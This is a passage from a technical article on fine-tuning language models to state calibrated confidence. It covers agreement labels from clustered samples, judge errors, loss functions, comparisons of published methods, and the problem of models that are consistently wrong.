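The algorithm takes the Henry I answers in the order given above and tests them for mutual entailment. The first "Yorkshire" opens a group, and the next four answers join it after one comparison each. The first "Selby, Yorkshire" doesn't match that group, so it opens a second. The other two Selby answers need two comparisons each, because the algorithm tries "Yorkshire" first. The first "Lancashire" matches neither group after two comparisons and opens a third, which the second "Lancashire" joins on its third comparison. This takes 14 comparisons, or 28 passes of the NLI model, while comparing every pair would take 45 comparisons, or 90 passes.

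The sampled answers to most questions fall into few groups. In experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, ten samples from a 30-billion-parameter model formed an average of 1.9 groups for trivia questions the model answered correctly and 3.9 for those it got wrong.

The shortcut assumes that sameness is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This is true of meaning itself, but some tests for sameness aren't transitive, and with those the label can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose three samples are "Yorkshire", "Selby, Yorkshire" and "Whitby, Yorkshire", and the test counts two answers as the same if either entails the other. Each town matches "Yorkshire", but the towns don't match each other. If "Yorkshire" comes first, it becomes the representative, both towns join its group, and the largest share is 1. If "Selby, Yorkshire"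 comes first, "Yorkshire" joins its group but "Whitby, Yorkshire" starts another, and the largest share is 0.67.

With mutual entailment, the order of the samples can change the groups only when the judge makes a mistake. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups might depend on the order, but they inspected the output and found no noticeable problem. A trainer who uses a looser rule can run the algorithm on the same samples in several orders and see how often the label changes.

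The order of the samples doesn't matter if the reference answer comes first. Cao and colleagues start with the greedy answer, so it represents the first group, and they compare every later answer with it before any other. The first group then holds exactly the samples that match the greedy answer. The remaining groups don't affect this label, so comparing each sample only with the reference, as Ni and colleagues and Wang and Stengel-Eskin do, gives the same result.

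Full clustering is still necessary when the reference is the modal answer, because the modal answer is unknown until the groups are complete. It also protects against an unusual greedy answer. If the greedy answer is "Selby, Yorkshire", a strict comparison gives 0.3 and does not show that five other samples agreed on something simpler.

### How judging errors change the label

Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model against their own hand labels for 300 samples from each of two question collections. At ordinary sampling temperatures, it correctly judged 92.7% of the trivia answers and about 95% of the answers to questions on a given passage. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy dropped to 61%. Cao and colleagues warn that small NLI models may also miss fine differences in meaning and do worse on unfamiliar material.

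No kind of judge is clearly best. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groupings by a language model, an NLI model and an embedding method with a human rater's grouping of the same answers. Scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement, and each method came first on at least one measure.

Grouping sampled answers imperfectly is still better than not grouping them. When Cao and colleagues skipped the clustering and offered every sampled answer as a separate option, the AUROC of their confidence scores fell for all seven models they tested, by 0.016 to 0.066 on trivia and by 0.055 to 0.111 on questions people typed into Google. Their method has the model choose among its own answers, so these drops show that grouping helps but don't measure how much it improves an agreement label.

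Even a small error rate has a large effect on the highest labels. Suppose all ten samples mean the same as the reference answer, but the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, independently each time. The label is 1.0 only if the judge accepts all ten samples, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so about four in ten unanimous questions would get a lower label. If the judge rejected 7.3% of true matches, the overall error rate Kuhn and colleagues found on trivia, fewer than half would keep a label of 1.0.

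The judge's errors are not independent. If the reference is oddly worded, the judge may reject nearly every sample for the same reason, and the label can fall close to zero even though the samples all agree. Independent errors would do little harm, since most of the lowered labels would be 0.9.

Wrong merges raise labels instead. Let p be the true share of samples that match the reference, s the share of true matches that the judge splits, and m the share of different answers that it merges with the reference. The average label is then

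p(1 − s) + (1 − p)m

If s and m are both 5%, a true share of 1.0 gives an average label of 0.95, a share of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a share of 0.1 gives 0.14. Splits mainly affect questions the model answers consistently, while merges mainly affect questions it answers inconsistently. Drawing more samples doesn't correct either error, because both shift the average label.

Merging different answers is more dangerous for training than splitting equivalent ones. If a model answers KRAS G12C in five samples and KRAS G12D in the other five, the correct agreement is 0.5. A judge that overlooks the last letter gives 1.0, which trains the model to state complete confidence in an answer it gives only half the time. Where answers differ by a letter, a digit or a unit, string matching may be safer than a test of meaning, even though it splits paraphrases.

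### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace and disagree on the profession, so researchers break long answers into single claims and measure agreement on each claim rather than on the whole answer.

The simplest way to score a claim in a biography is to sample several other biographies and check how many entail it. If six out of ten entail that Henry I was born in Yorkshire, the claim gets 0.6. The check runs only from biography to claim, since a single claim never entails a whole biography. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used this method as a baseline on biographies of 183 people and obtained an ECE of 0.162 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for Gemma 3 4B. Asking the same models whether each claim was correct gave a much worse ECE, 0.433 and 0.527 respectively. Averaging the agreement over all the claims in a biography also roughly indicates what share of them are correct,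 with a correlation of 0.47 for Qwen and 0.63 for Gemma.

This method is biased because a biography that never mentions the birthplace does not entail the claim, and so counts against it. Claims about minor details will therefore get low confidence labels even when the model would answer correctly every time if asked about them.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by turning each claim into questions with short answers. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions to which the claim might be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times in as few words as possible. For each question, DeBERTa then grouped the three answers and the original claim by meaning. The researchers measured how widely each set was spread across the groups and averaged the result over the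 six questions. A trainer who wanted an agreement label could instead count how many of the eighteen new answers match the claim.

This procedure requires much more generation, 2,700 short answers for 150 claims, and adds a new source of error. Farquhar and colleagues found that most of its mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the claim. They also needed a special rule for refusals, because GPT-4 often replied that the information was not available, and an ordinary count could treat these similar replies as firm agreement. If more than half of the answers to a question contained such a phrase, they set the uncertainty to its maximum. Trainers who use short questions need a similar rule, or a model that says "I don't know" ten times will get a confidence label of 1.0.

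### Semantic entropy and the share of the largest group

Both papers that established mutual entailment for this purpose used the groups to compute semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, estimated either from the token probabilities of the answers in the group or as the fraction of samples that fall into it. Farquhar and colleagues call the version with fractions discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well as the version with token probabilities. For the Henry I answers, discrete semantic entropy is 1.37 nats with string match, 1.03 with mutual entailment and 0.50 with one-way entailment.

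Semantic entropy is a good predictor of which questions a model is likely to get wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that the number of groups alone predicted errors almost as well as semantic entropy on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.83, but much less well on questions about a passage, with 0.66 against 0.77.

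As a training target for stated confidence, however, a group's share of the samples has two advantages over entropy. First, the share is specific to each answer. When mutual entailment decides the groups, "Yorkshire" gets 0.5 and "Lancashire" 0.2, but the entropy is 1.03 whichever answer the model displays. Second, the model can state the share directly as a percentage, whereas entropy has to be converted first because it can be as high as 2.30 for ten samples.

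Cao and colleagues tried one such conversion, using the number of groups to scale the entropy to between 0 and 1. The Brier scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.16 on trivia, but from 0.19 to 0.26 on the Google questions. The worst of these scores is no better than stating 50% every time would achieve. Semantic entropy is also no better than the agreement label at detecting an error that every sample repeats, because both depend only on how the samples fall into groups.

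## Building the training examples and fine-tuning on them

After computing a label, the trainer turns it into text for the model to learn. Eight of the ten answers about Henry I name Yorkshire, so a finished training example could look like this:

| Part | Text | Choice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | In which English county was Henry I born? State your confidence from 0% to 100%. | the model gets the same instruction in training and in use |
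| Answer | Yorkshire. | the modal answer |
| Confidence | Confidence: 80% | the agreement label, placed after the answer |

Training then makes this output more probable by reducing the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the sum of −ln p over the output tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. If the model gives "80" a probability of 0.1 after the word "Confidence", that token adds 2.3 to the loss, but if training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. Trainers normally leave the input tokens out of the sum because the model never has to generate them.

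The request for a confidence number is necessary. Training collapsed when Jang and colleagues removed the request and had the model put the number in a second answer field.

### Which answer to write

If the loss covers the answer, training on the modal answer can make the model give that answer more often, while the confidence label still reflects how often it did so before fine-tuning. For example, a model that named Yorkshire 80% of the time sees only "Yorkshire" in the training examples for that question, so it may then name Yorkshire 95% of the time and still state 80%. This leaves the model slightly underconfident if the answer is right, and makes the mistake more frequent if it is wrong.

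Eikema and colleagues avoid this by turning all ten samples into training examples, each with its own confidence. They compare each answer with the other nine, so that it doesn't count as support for itself. In the Henry I example, an answer that names Yorkshire is compatible with seven of the other nine (0.78), and one that names Lancashire is compatible with one (0.11). Eight examples therefore call a Yorkshire answer "quite likely", and two call Lancashire "almost impossible". A model that learns these examples perfectly will still answer Lancashire a fifth of the time, but will call that answer "almost impossible". The researchers sampled twenty answers per question before and after training, and found that the mix of answers changed little.

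If a trainer instead used an answer key to write the correct answer into every example, any correct answer that the model never gave when sampled would have an agreement fraction of zero. Those examples would teach the model to state correct answers with no confidence.

### Confidence before or after the answer

A language model writes from left to right, so its stated confidence can depend on its answer only if the answer comes first. If the confidence comes first, it can depend only on the question, and the model then generates its answer with that number already in the text.

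Jang and colleagues tried both orders on grade-school mathematics with Llama 3.2 3B. With the number first, training lowered accuracy, and the drop was sharp unless they added a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens away from the original model's. With the number last, both accuracy and calibration improved without the penalty.

A confidence label for one particular answer has to come after that answer, because the model can't base the number on an answer it hasn't generated yet. When the label applies to the whole question, the order affects the number less. Jang and colleagues used labels of this kind, and their trained model was about equally well calibrated whether it stated its confidence before or after the reasoning. Putting the number last is still the safer default, because it then can't affect the answer.

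### Which tokens the loss covers

The loss can cover the whole output or only the confidence. Confidence-Supervised Fine-Tuning, the method of Jang and colleagues, has the model write its reasoning and answer freely. It applies the loss only to the tokens in the confidence field, so the examples don't teach the model any particular answer, right or wrong.

The answers can still change, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the stated confidence. After training, the average response to the mathematics problems grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. On a harder mathematics test not used in training, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. The model also rechecked its work in 20% of responses, up from under 1.5%. These changes happened to be helpful, but a trainer who needs the answers to stay the same can generate them with the original model and use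 the fine-tuned one only for the confidence.

If the loss covers every token, the confidence may be only two or three tokens out of several hundred. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the confidence tokens extra weight when training Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. Removing the extra weight raised the ECE on unfamiliar question collections from 0.113 to 0.129, so the weighting helps a little.

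Reasoning models sometimes also mention a confidence in the middle of their reasoning. In one trace that Xi and colleagues collected, the model had to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. It chose York (the answer is Glasgow), wrote that its confidence was "around 85%", and repeated 85 at the end. The researchers changed both numbers to 66, the new label, and left the rest of the text alone. They then had another language model reject any example whose wording no longer matched its number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.

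Training only the final confidence number can leave it in conflict with the confidence stated in the reasoning. Xi and colleagues applied one such method, from *ConfTuner* (2025), to the same Qwen model. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. With Xi and colleagues' own method, that share was 0.1%.

### What the model learns from conflicting labels

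A model cannot learn a separate label for every question it will ever see. It has to give similar numbers to questions that look alike to it, even if their labels differ. Suppose half of a group of indistinguishable questions have a label of 1.0 and the other half 0.2. If the model outputs a single number c and the loss is squared error, the average loss is

½(1 − c)² + ½(0.2 − c)²

which is lowest at c = 0.6, the mean of the labels. This is the right number for a question the model knows only as a member of the group.

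Cross-entropy treats "100%" and "20%" as separate pieces of text. The average loss is

−½ ln p(100%) − ½ ln p(20%)

which is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half. It never learns to state 60%, because no example contains that number. Greedy decoding then picks whichever of the two has a slight edge, and it picks the same one for every question in the group.

An uneven split makes the effect clearer. Suppose 60% of the labels are 1.0 and 40% are 0.2, with a mean of 0.68:

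| Loss | What the model learns | Number it states under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on a single number | the mean, 0.68 | 68% |
| Cross-entropy on number tokens | a probability of 0.6 for "100%" and 0.4 for "20%" | 100% |
| Squared error averaged over number tokens | all the probability on the number nearest the mean | 70%, if it can only use multiples of ten |

With cross-entropy, the model is therefore overconfident by 32 points on this group, even though it has learned the label distribution perfectly. Cross-entropy also ignores how far apart two numbers are. If the label is 80%, a model that favours 70% can have the same loss as one that favours 10%.

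One remedy, for someone with access to the token probabilities, is to average the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The other is to train with the loss in the last row, which multiplies the probability of each possible number by its squared distance from the label and adds up the results. *ConfTuner* uses a loss of this type, called a tokenized Brier score, and tries scales of 0–100% and 0–9.

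Eikema and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained one version of OLMo2 13B with cross-entropy to write hedging words, and another with squared error to output a number. On 932 test questions, the second version gave about 98% of its answers a confidence between 0.1 and 0.7, and never went above 0.8. The first version called 34% of its answers "impossible" and 9% "very likely" or "certain". The comparison isn't exact, since the numbers came from an extra output layer rather than generated text, but squared error pulled the confidence towards the middle.

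### Three published methods

Researchers have combined these choices in different ways. In *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the idea, the model states its confidence as a number and explains its doubts. Huang and colleagues call their method Self-Calibration, and Eikema and colleagues call theirs faithful uncertainty tuning.

| | SaySelf | Self-Calibration | Faithful uncertainty tuning |
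|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 90,000 multi-step questions | 18,000 from nine collections | 5,654 factual questions |
| Samples per question | 100 at temperature 1.2 | several at a varying temperature | 10 at temperature 1 |
| Label | share of samples in the cluster of a correct response | weighted agreement with each response | share of the other nine samples that don't contradict the answer |
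| Form of the confidence | a number up to 10 | the probability of "Yes" | hedging words |
| Loss | cross-entropy on the whole output, then reinforcement learning | a form of squared error on the confidence, plus cross-entropy on some answers | cross-entropy on the whole hedged answer |
| Needs an answer key | yes | no | no |

SaySelf bases its confidence label on the relative size of a cluster of sampled responses, but it uses the cluster that the correct response came from, which may not be the largest. Xu and colleagues group the 100 responses by embedding similarity, pick one response from each cluster at random, and check each pick against the answer key. The correct response goes into the training example, and the label is the size of its cluster divided by 100, converted to a ten-point scale. Suppose 60 responses give one wrong answer, 30 give the right answer and the other ten are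 scattered. SaySelf would label the right answer 3 out of 10, whereas an agreement label would be 0.6 and apply to the most common answer, which is wrong. The SaySelf label is therefore close to a correctness label, though it can be lower because correct responses with different reasoning may fall into separate clusters.

The answer key has two further roles in SaySelf. The researchers use it to discard every question for which no pick is correct, so the model never sees an example of low confidence in a wrong answer. They also use it in a second stage of training, because they found that the first stage produced confidence levels that were too uniform. In this stage, the model answers new prompts and receives the reward

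R = 1 − 2(y − c)²

where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated with full confidence earns −1. A model that is right 30% of the time earns an average of 0.58 if it states 30% and −0.40 if it states 100%. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

Between the answer and the number, the model writes a short account of what it is unsure about. GPT-4 wrote these accounts for the training examples by comparing the responses from different clusters.

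Xu and colleagues report lower calibration error and no loss of accuracy, but their formula for expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and outcome over single answers instead of the usual bins. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.42 by this formula. If it always stated 100%, it would get a better score, 0.30. If they computed their results this way, the results are not evidence of good calibration.

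Self-Calibration is closer to training on a true agreement label. Its labels are soft self-consistency scores, which weight each sample by the model's own judgement of it and need no answer key. Huang and colleagues ask the model whether its answer is correct and train the probability of "Yes" to match the label. Their loss, SmoothL1, is squared for small gaps and linear for large ones. With its usual settings, it equals half the squared error for any gap between two probabilities, so training pushes the model toward the average of conflicting labels. The model does not write its confidence as a number, so a user who sees only the text cannot see it.

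They also train the model to repeat its own answers, but only those with a label above a threshold. Without an answer key, this reinforces any mistake the model makes consistently. This training did little visible harm in their experiments on three models and six test collections. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 18 combinations and fell by less than one percentage point in the other three.

The ECE fell in all 18 combinations, sometimes by more than half. For Llama 3.1 8B, it dropped from 13.7% to 3.8% on grade-school mathematics and from 27.9% to 9.7% on a counting task absent from the training data. Discrimination improved less reliably. The AUROC rose in 13 combinations and fell in five.

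Some of the largest drops in ECE are also weak evidence of the labels' quality. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B answered 89% of the grade-school problems correctly but had an ECE of 87%, so it must have given "Yes" a very low probability even when its answer was right. Training on almost any sensible labels would have corrected this.

Faithful uncertainty tuning produces ordinary sentences with a hedge. In one version, another language model inserts the hedge into the sentence ("It is very likely that Woody Allen directed Anything Else"). In the other, a template adds it at the end ("It is very likely"). Preparing the examples took 15 hours, and fine-tuning one model took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

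Eikema and colleagues evaluate the result with a measure from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). Each answer scores one minus the gap between how certain it sounds and how strongly the model's other samples support it. The measure averages these scores within ten bands of agreement and then across the bands, so each band counts equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

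That is roughly where models start. Yona and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini models given an ordinary prompt scored 0.52 to 0.57, because they almost never hedged. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the score only sometimes, to 0.70 at best. *MetaFaith* (2025) also found poor scores by default and gains of up to 0.2 from prompting. Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned three models with the hedge worked into the sentence, which raised their scores from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. OLMo2 13B, which was trained on only one collection of questions, did nearly as well on two others. Its accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points.

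A high score does not prove that the hedges follow the agreement. A model that called every answer "possible", a confidence of about 0.5, would be off by 0.25 on average across the ten bands and would score 0.75. The squared-error version has the highest score on the main test in the original comparison, 0.81, even though its confidence stays near the middle. Better evidence for the versions that use words is that their hedges vary widely and that their sampled answers to the same question have different hedges.

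The wording is also a problem at the low end of the scale, where an answer that no other sample supports gets a label of zero and the hedge "impossible", although the model has just given that answer. Eikema and colleagues tried another scale that starts at "highly improbable", and it scored slightly higher, 0.80 against 0.78. It is also more accurate, since a model that gives an answer 10% of the time can easily produce it only once in ten samples.

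### Should the number report agreement or the chance of being right?

Eikema et al. and Yona et al. consider an agreement label the right target, not just an easier-to-get substitute for a correctness label. Yona et al. argue that if a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, it should not state one firmly and leave out the other. A firm answer misrepresents the model's uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct.

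A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't reflect how consistently it answers. It could state its overall accuracy every time, while always repeating some answers and picking others almost at random. Eikema and colleagues object that methods aimed at correctness tie confidence to error rates on a dataset instead of the model's own uncertainty about a particular answer. Such methods also need graded answers, and they may change the model's beliefs as well as the confidence it reports. Faithful uncertainty tuning leaves the beliefs unchanged, and a trainer can repeat it if the model's knowledge later improves.

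The problem with this position is that readers take the words to indicate how likely an answer is to be true. Yona and colleagues themselves define how decisive an answer sounds as the probability of its being true that someone would infer from the response alone. Their measure therefore compares a reader's estimate of truth with how often the model repeats itself. A model that gives the same false answer in every sample, without hedging, gets a perfect score. Eikema and colleagues take their hedges from studies of the probabilities people attach to such words, and they acknowledge that confidently wrong answers can still mislead users.

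Both sides have a point, and the wording can settle much of the dispute. A model that says "I gave this answer in eight out of ten attempts" reports its agreement accurately without claiming that the answer is true. Most readers take "80% confident" as a claim about whether the answer is true, so a trainer who wants the model to say that should first check how often answers with 80% agreement are right.

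### Agreement and correctness labels in the same experiment

Most papers use only one kind of label, which makes it hard to tell how much the choice matters. Xi and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, compared agreement fractions and counts of correct samples with a third kind of label that they prefer. It comes from a probe, a simple statistical model that uses the language model's internal activations just before the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They built the probe from the activations and graded answers for 10,000 trivia questions, so this method still depends on an answer key, though the finished probe can score new answers without one.

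They sampled 20 answers per question, wrote one of the three labels into each of the model's own reasoning traces, and left the rest of the trace unchanged. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of these traces. The table shows the ECE on trivia questions like those in training, and the ECE and AUROC averaged over three other collections of factual questions.

| Model and label | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
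|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-14B, correctness label | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B, agreement label | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-14B, probe label | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Ministral-3-8B, original stated confidence | 0.247 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Ministral-3-8B, correctness label | 0.123 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Ministral-3-8B, agreement label | 0.052 | 0.169 | 0.722 |
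| Ministral-3-8B, probe label | 0.029 | 0.140 | 0.783 |

The agreement label did about as well as the correctness label for Qwen and had a clearly lower ECE for Ministral. This is the best evidence so far that a trainer without an answer key can still improve stated confidence a great deal. However, the samples came from a temperature of 1.5, while the tests used 0.6. The higher temperature lowers agreement, which may have offset some of the overconfidence that repeated mistakes would otherwise cause. An ECE of 0.236 on unfamiliar questions is also still poor.

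Surprisingly, the probe label beats the correctness label even though it is less accurate. When the researchers repeated the experiment with multiple-choice questions, the typical error in estimating the model's accuracy on a training question was 0.255 for the probe and 0.066 for the correctness label. Yet the model trained on the probe's labels had about a fifth of the ECE of the model trained on correctness labels.

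Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn because they depend only on the model's internal state, so the fine-tuned model can find the same pattern in a new question. Correctness labels also reflect differences between questions that don't appear in the internal state, and the model can only memorize those. To test this, they trained Qwen on two hybrid sets of labels. One set ranked the examples by correctness but used the probe's values, and training on it gave an ECE of 0.233 on unfamiliar questions, no better than before. The other used the probe's ranking with the correctness labels' values and gave an ECE of 0.145.

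Labels for the whole question also worked slightly better than labels for single answers. When every answer to a question received the average of that question's probe scores as its label, Qwen's ECE on unfamiliar questions fell further, to 0.099. The probe was poor at distinguishing a model's right answers from its wrong ones on the same question, so the differences between those answers' scores seem to have added more noise than information.

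Even with the probe, confidence can stay high when the model repeats the same wrong answer, which is the main weakness of agreement. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of how the researchers ordered the options, every source of confidence they tested stayed between 0.65 and 0.89.

### The balance of high and low labels

Accurate confidence labels can still be useless for training if nearly all of them are the same. Cacioli had this problem in April 2026 with Gemma 3 4B and 2,000 trivia questions. He had preregistered a plan to train only on questions whose modal answer was correct, so that the model would not learn to repeat false answers. This left 1,107 questions. On at least 87% of them, all ten samples were correct, so the target confidence was 95%. A model can get a low loss on such examples by writing 95% every time.

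Fine-tuning on the filtered questions made the stated confidence worse. The AUROC on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of them. Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 729 that had no correct samples and a target confidence of 5%. The AUROC rose to 0.774.

To find out what caused the rise, he trained another copy of the model on the same questions, answers and confidence figures, but shuffled the figures among the questions at random. The format and the proportions of high and low figures were unchanged, so any benefit from those would have shown up in this copy too. Its AUROC was 0.501, which is chance level, so the improvement must have come from the link between each question and its own confidence figure.

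Trainers should run this control routinely, because the ECE can fall even when the labels carry no information. Jang and colleagues also trained their Llama model on random labels, and its ECE fell from 0.21 to about 0.11, compared with 0.06 when they used proper labels. Much of the overconfidence went away simply because the model stated high numbers less often.

The accuracy of Cacioli's improved model fell by 7.5 percentage points, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The false answers in the unfiltered training set probably did not cause the drop, because the model trained only on correct modal answers lost almost exactly as much accuracy. For both models, the training loss covered the answer as well as the confidence.

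The second shortcoming is that the model stated either 5% or 95% on 992 of the 1,000 questions. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and on 77% of those where it stated 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. We would expect this result from cross-entropy, since 85% of the training labels were at one extreme or the other, and a model that cannot tell the questions apart will state the more common extreme. The experiment also used one model and one training run per condition, and Cacioli makes clear that the successful version was not part of the registered plan.

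These were correctness labels, and the paper's most striking number, an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample "self-consistency," also relies on correctness. The self-consistency score counts how many samples match the answer key, so it naturally predicts whether the model's answer to the same question is right. The AUROC doesn't show how well agreement among the samples would have predicted correctness.

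Rebalancing the labels can give a model more examples with low labels, but it also changes the confidence the model learns to state. In the earlier group of indistinguishable questions, half the labels are 1.0 and half are 0.2. If the trainer discards half of the questions labeled 1.0, the mean label drops from 0.60 to 0.47, and a model trained with squared error will state 47% where 60% would be right. A trainer who rebalances should therefore check calibration on questions in their natural proportions.

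Agreement labels are harder to balance than correctness labels. The 729 questions that Cacioli's model never answered correctly all had low correctness labels, but their agreement labels could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0. A hard question gets a low agreement label only when the model's wrong answers vary.

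## When the model is consistently wrong

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times. If all ten answers are "Canberra", the agreement label is 1.0. If all ten are "Sydney", which is wrong, the label is still 1.0 because it depends only on the distribution of the model's answers. Fine-tuning would teach the model to state 100% confidence in both cases.

Drawing more samples doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the share that give the most common answer approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Better clustering doesn't help either, since it only makes the count of matching answers more accurate.

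Agreement on a wrong answer can be high only if the model's errors are concentrated on that answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time. If the other 90% is divided equally among three wrong answers, each has a probability of 30%, and agreement will be low. If one wrong answer has the whole 90%, agreement will be about 90%. Khanbayov and Kurban derive a threshold from this. If no single wrong answer has more than 1/L of the total probability of wrong answers, then a modal answer with a probability above 1/L must be right. With L = 3, a modal answer with a probability above a third must be right. With L = 1, the errors can all be the same wrong answer, so no level of agreement guarantees that the modal answer is right.

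Calculating L requires an answer key. Khanbayov and Kurban measured it for three models that answer questions about charts. On questions where the modal answer was wrong, the median L was only 1.33 to 1.50. That corresponds to thresholds of 0.67 to 0.75, and about half of those questions would need a higher threshold.

### The cost in calibration and discrimination

Suppose a trainer labels 100 questions and later grades the modal answers:

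| Agreement label | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 20 | 50/70 = 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 10/30 = 0.33 |

If the model learns these labels perfectly, it states 100% on the first 70 questions and 40% on the other 30. Its calibration error is

ECE = 0.7 × |0.714 − 1.0| + 0.3 × |0.333 − 0.4| = 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22

so nearly all of the error comes from the questions with full agreement.

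For the AUROC, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 50 × 20 = 1,000 of them and the lower confidence in 10 × 20 = 200. The remaining 1,200 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,000 + 600) ÷ 2,400 = 0.67.

If the model's answers had varied on the 20 questions where it repeated an error, with agreement of 0.4, the ECE would be 0.10 and the AUROC 0.92. With graded answers, the trainer could lower the stated confidence on the first group, which has 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones, to 71%. That would fix the calibration, but the AUROC would stay at 0.67 because the right and wrong answers in that group would still have the same stated confidence.

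### How often models repeat an error

Larger models make fewer errors overall, but not fewer of the errors they repeat in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. They counted an error as self-consistent only if all fifteen samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, repeated the greedy answer. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total.

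A temperature this low makes unanimous answers more likely. An answer with probability 0.9 appears in all fifteen samples about a fifth of the time, so some of these errors are less consistent than they appear.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods tell wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
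|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy scores low because the selected errors are ones on which every sample agrees, while right answers sometimes vary a little. The drops in the other three rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples. Repeated errors resemble right answers in the model's token probabilities, its judgement of its own answer and, to a lesser extent, its internal activations.

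On hard questions, a model can be consistently wrong about as often as it is consistently right. In Ding's audit, 53 members of a graduate computer science course each sampled models' answers to an assigned set of questions. The table covers the science questions, a four-option multiple-choice set called GPQA Diamond. Each entry is one person's fifty samples for one question.

| Model | Average agreement | Modal answer right | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those entries |
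|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's, but they were right no more often. When agreement was at least 0.8, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Training on these agreement rates would teach GPT-4.1 to state at least 80% confidence in answers that are right about half the time. Chance in the sampling does not explain these errors, because on 28% of the questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 found agreement of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of the samples correct.

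The coursework data are imperfect because participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model produced the answers. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 of the questions, using known model versions and sampling twenty answers per question. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did (0.89 against 0.82), and each was right on 48% of the questions. GPT-4.1 also had the higher ECE (0.41 against 0.34), but 48 questions are too few to establish that difference. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so a model that repeats a right answer can be marked as consistently wrong.

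The problem extends beyond GPT-4.1. Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with only ten samples each and no control over the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of the answers with that much agreement were wrong.

### The effect of reasoning

Many current models reason at length before they answer, which makes them more accurate but also makes their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

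C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

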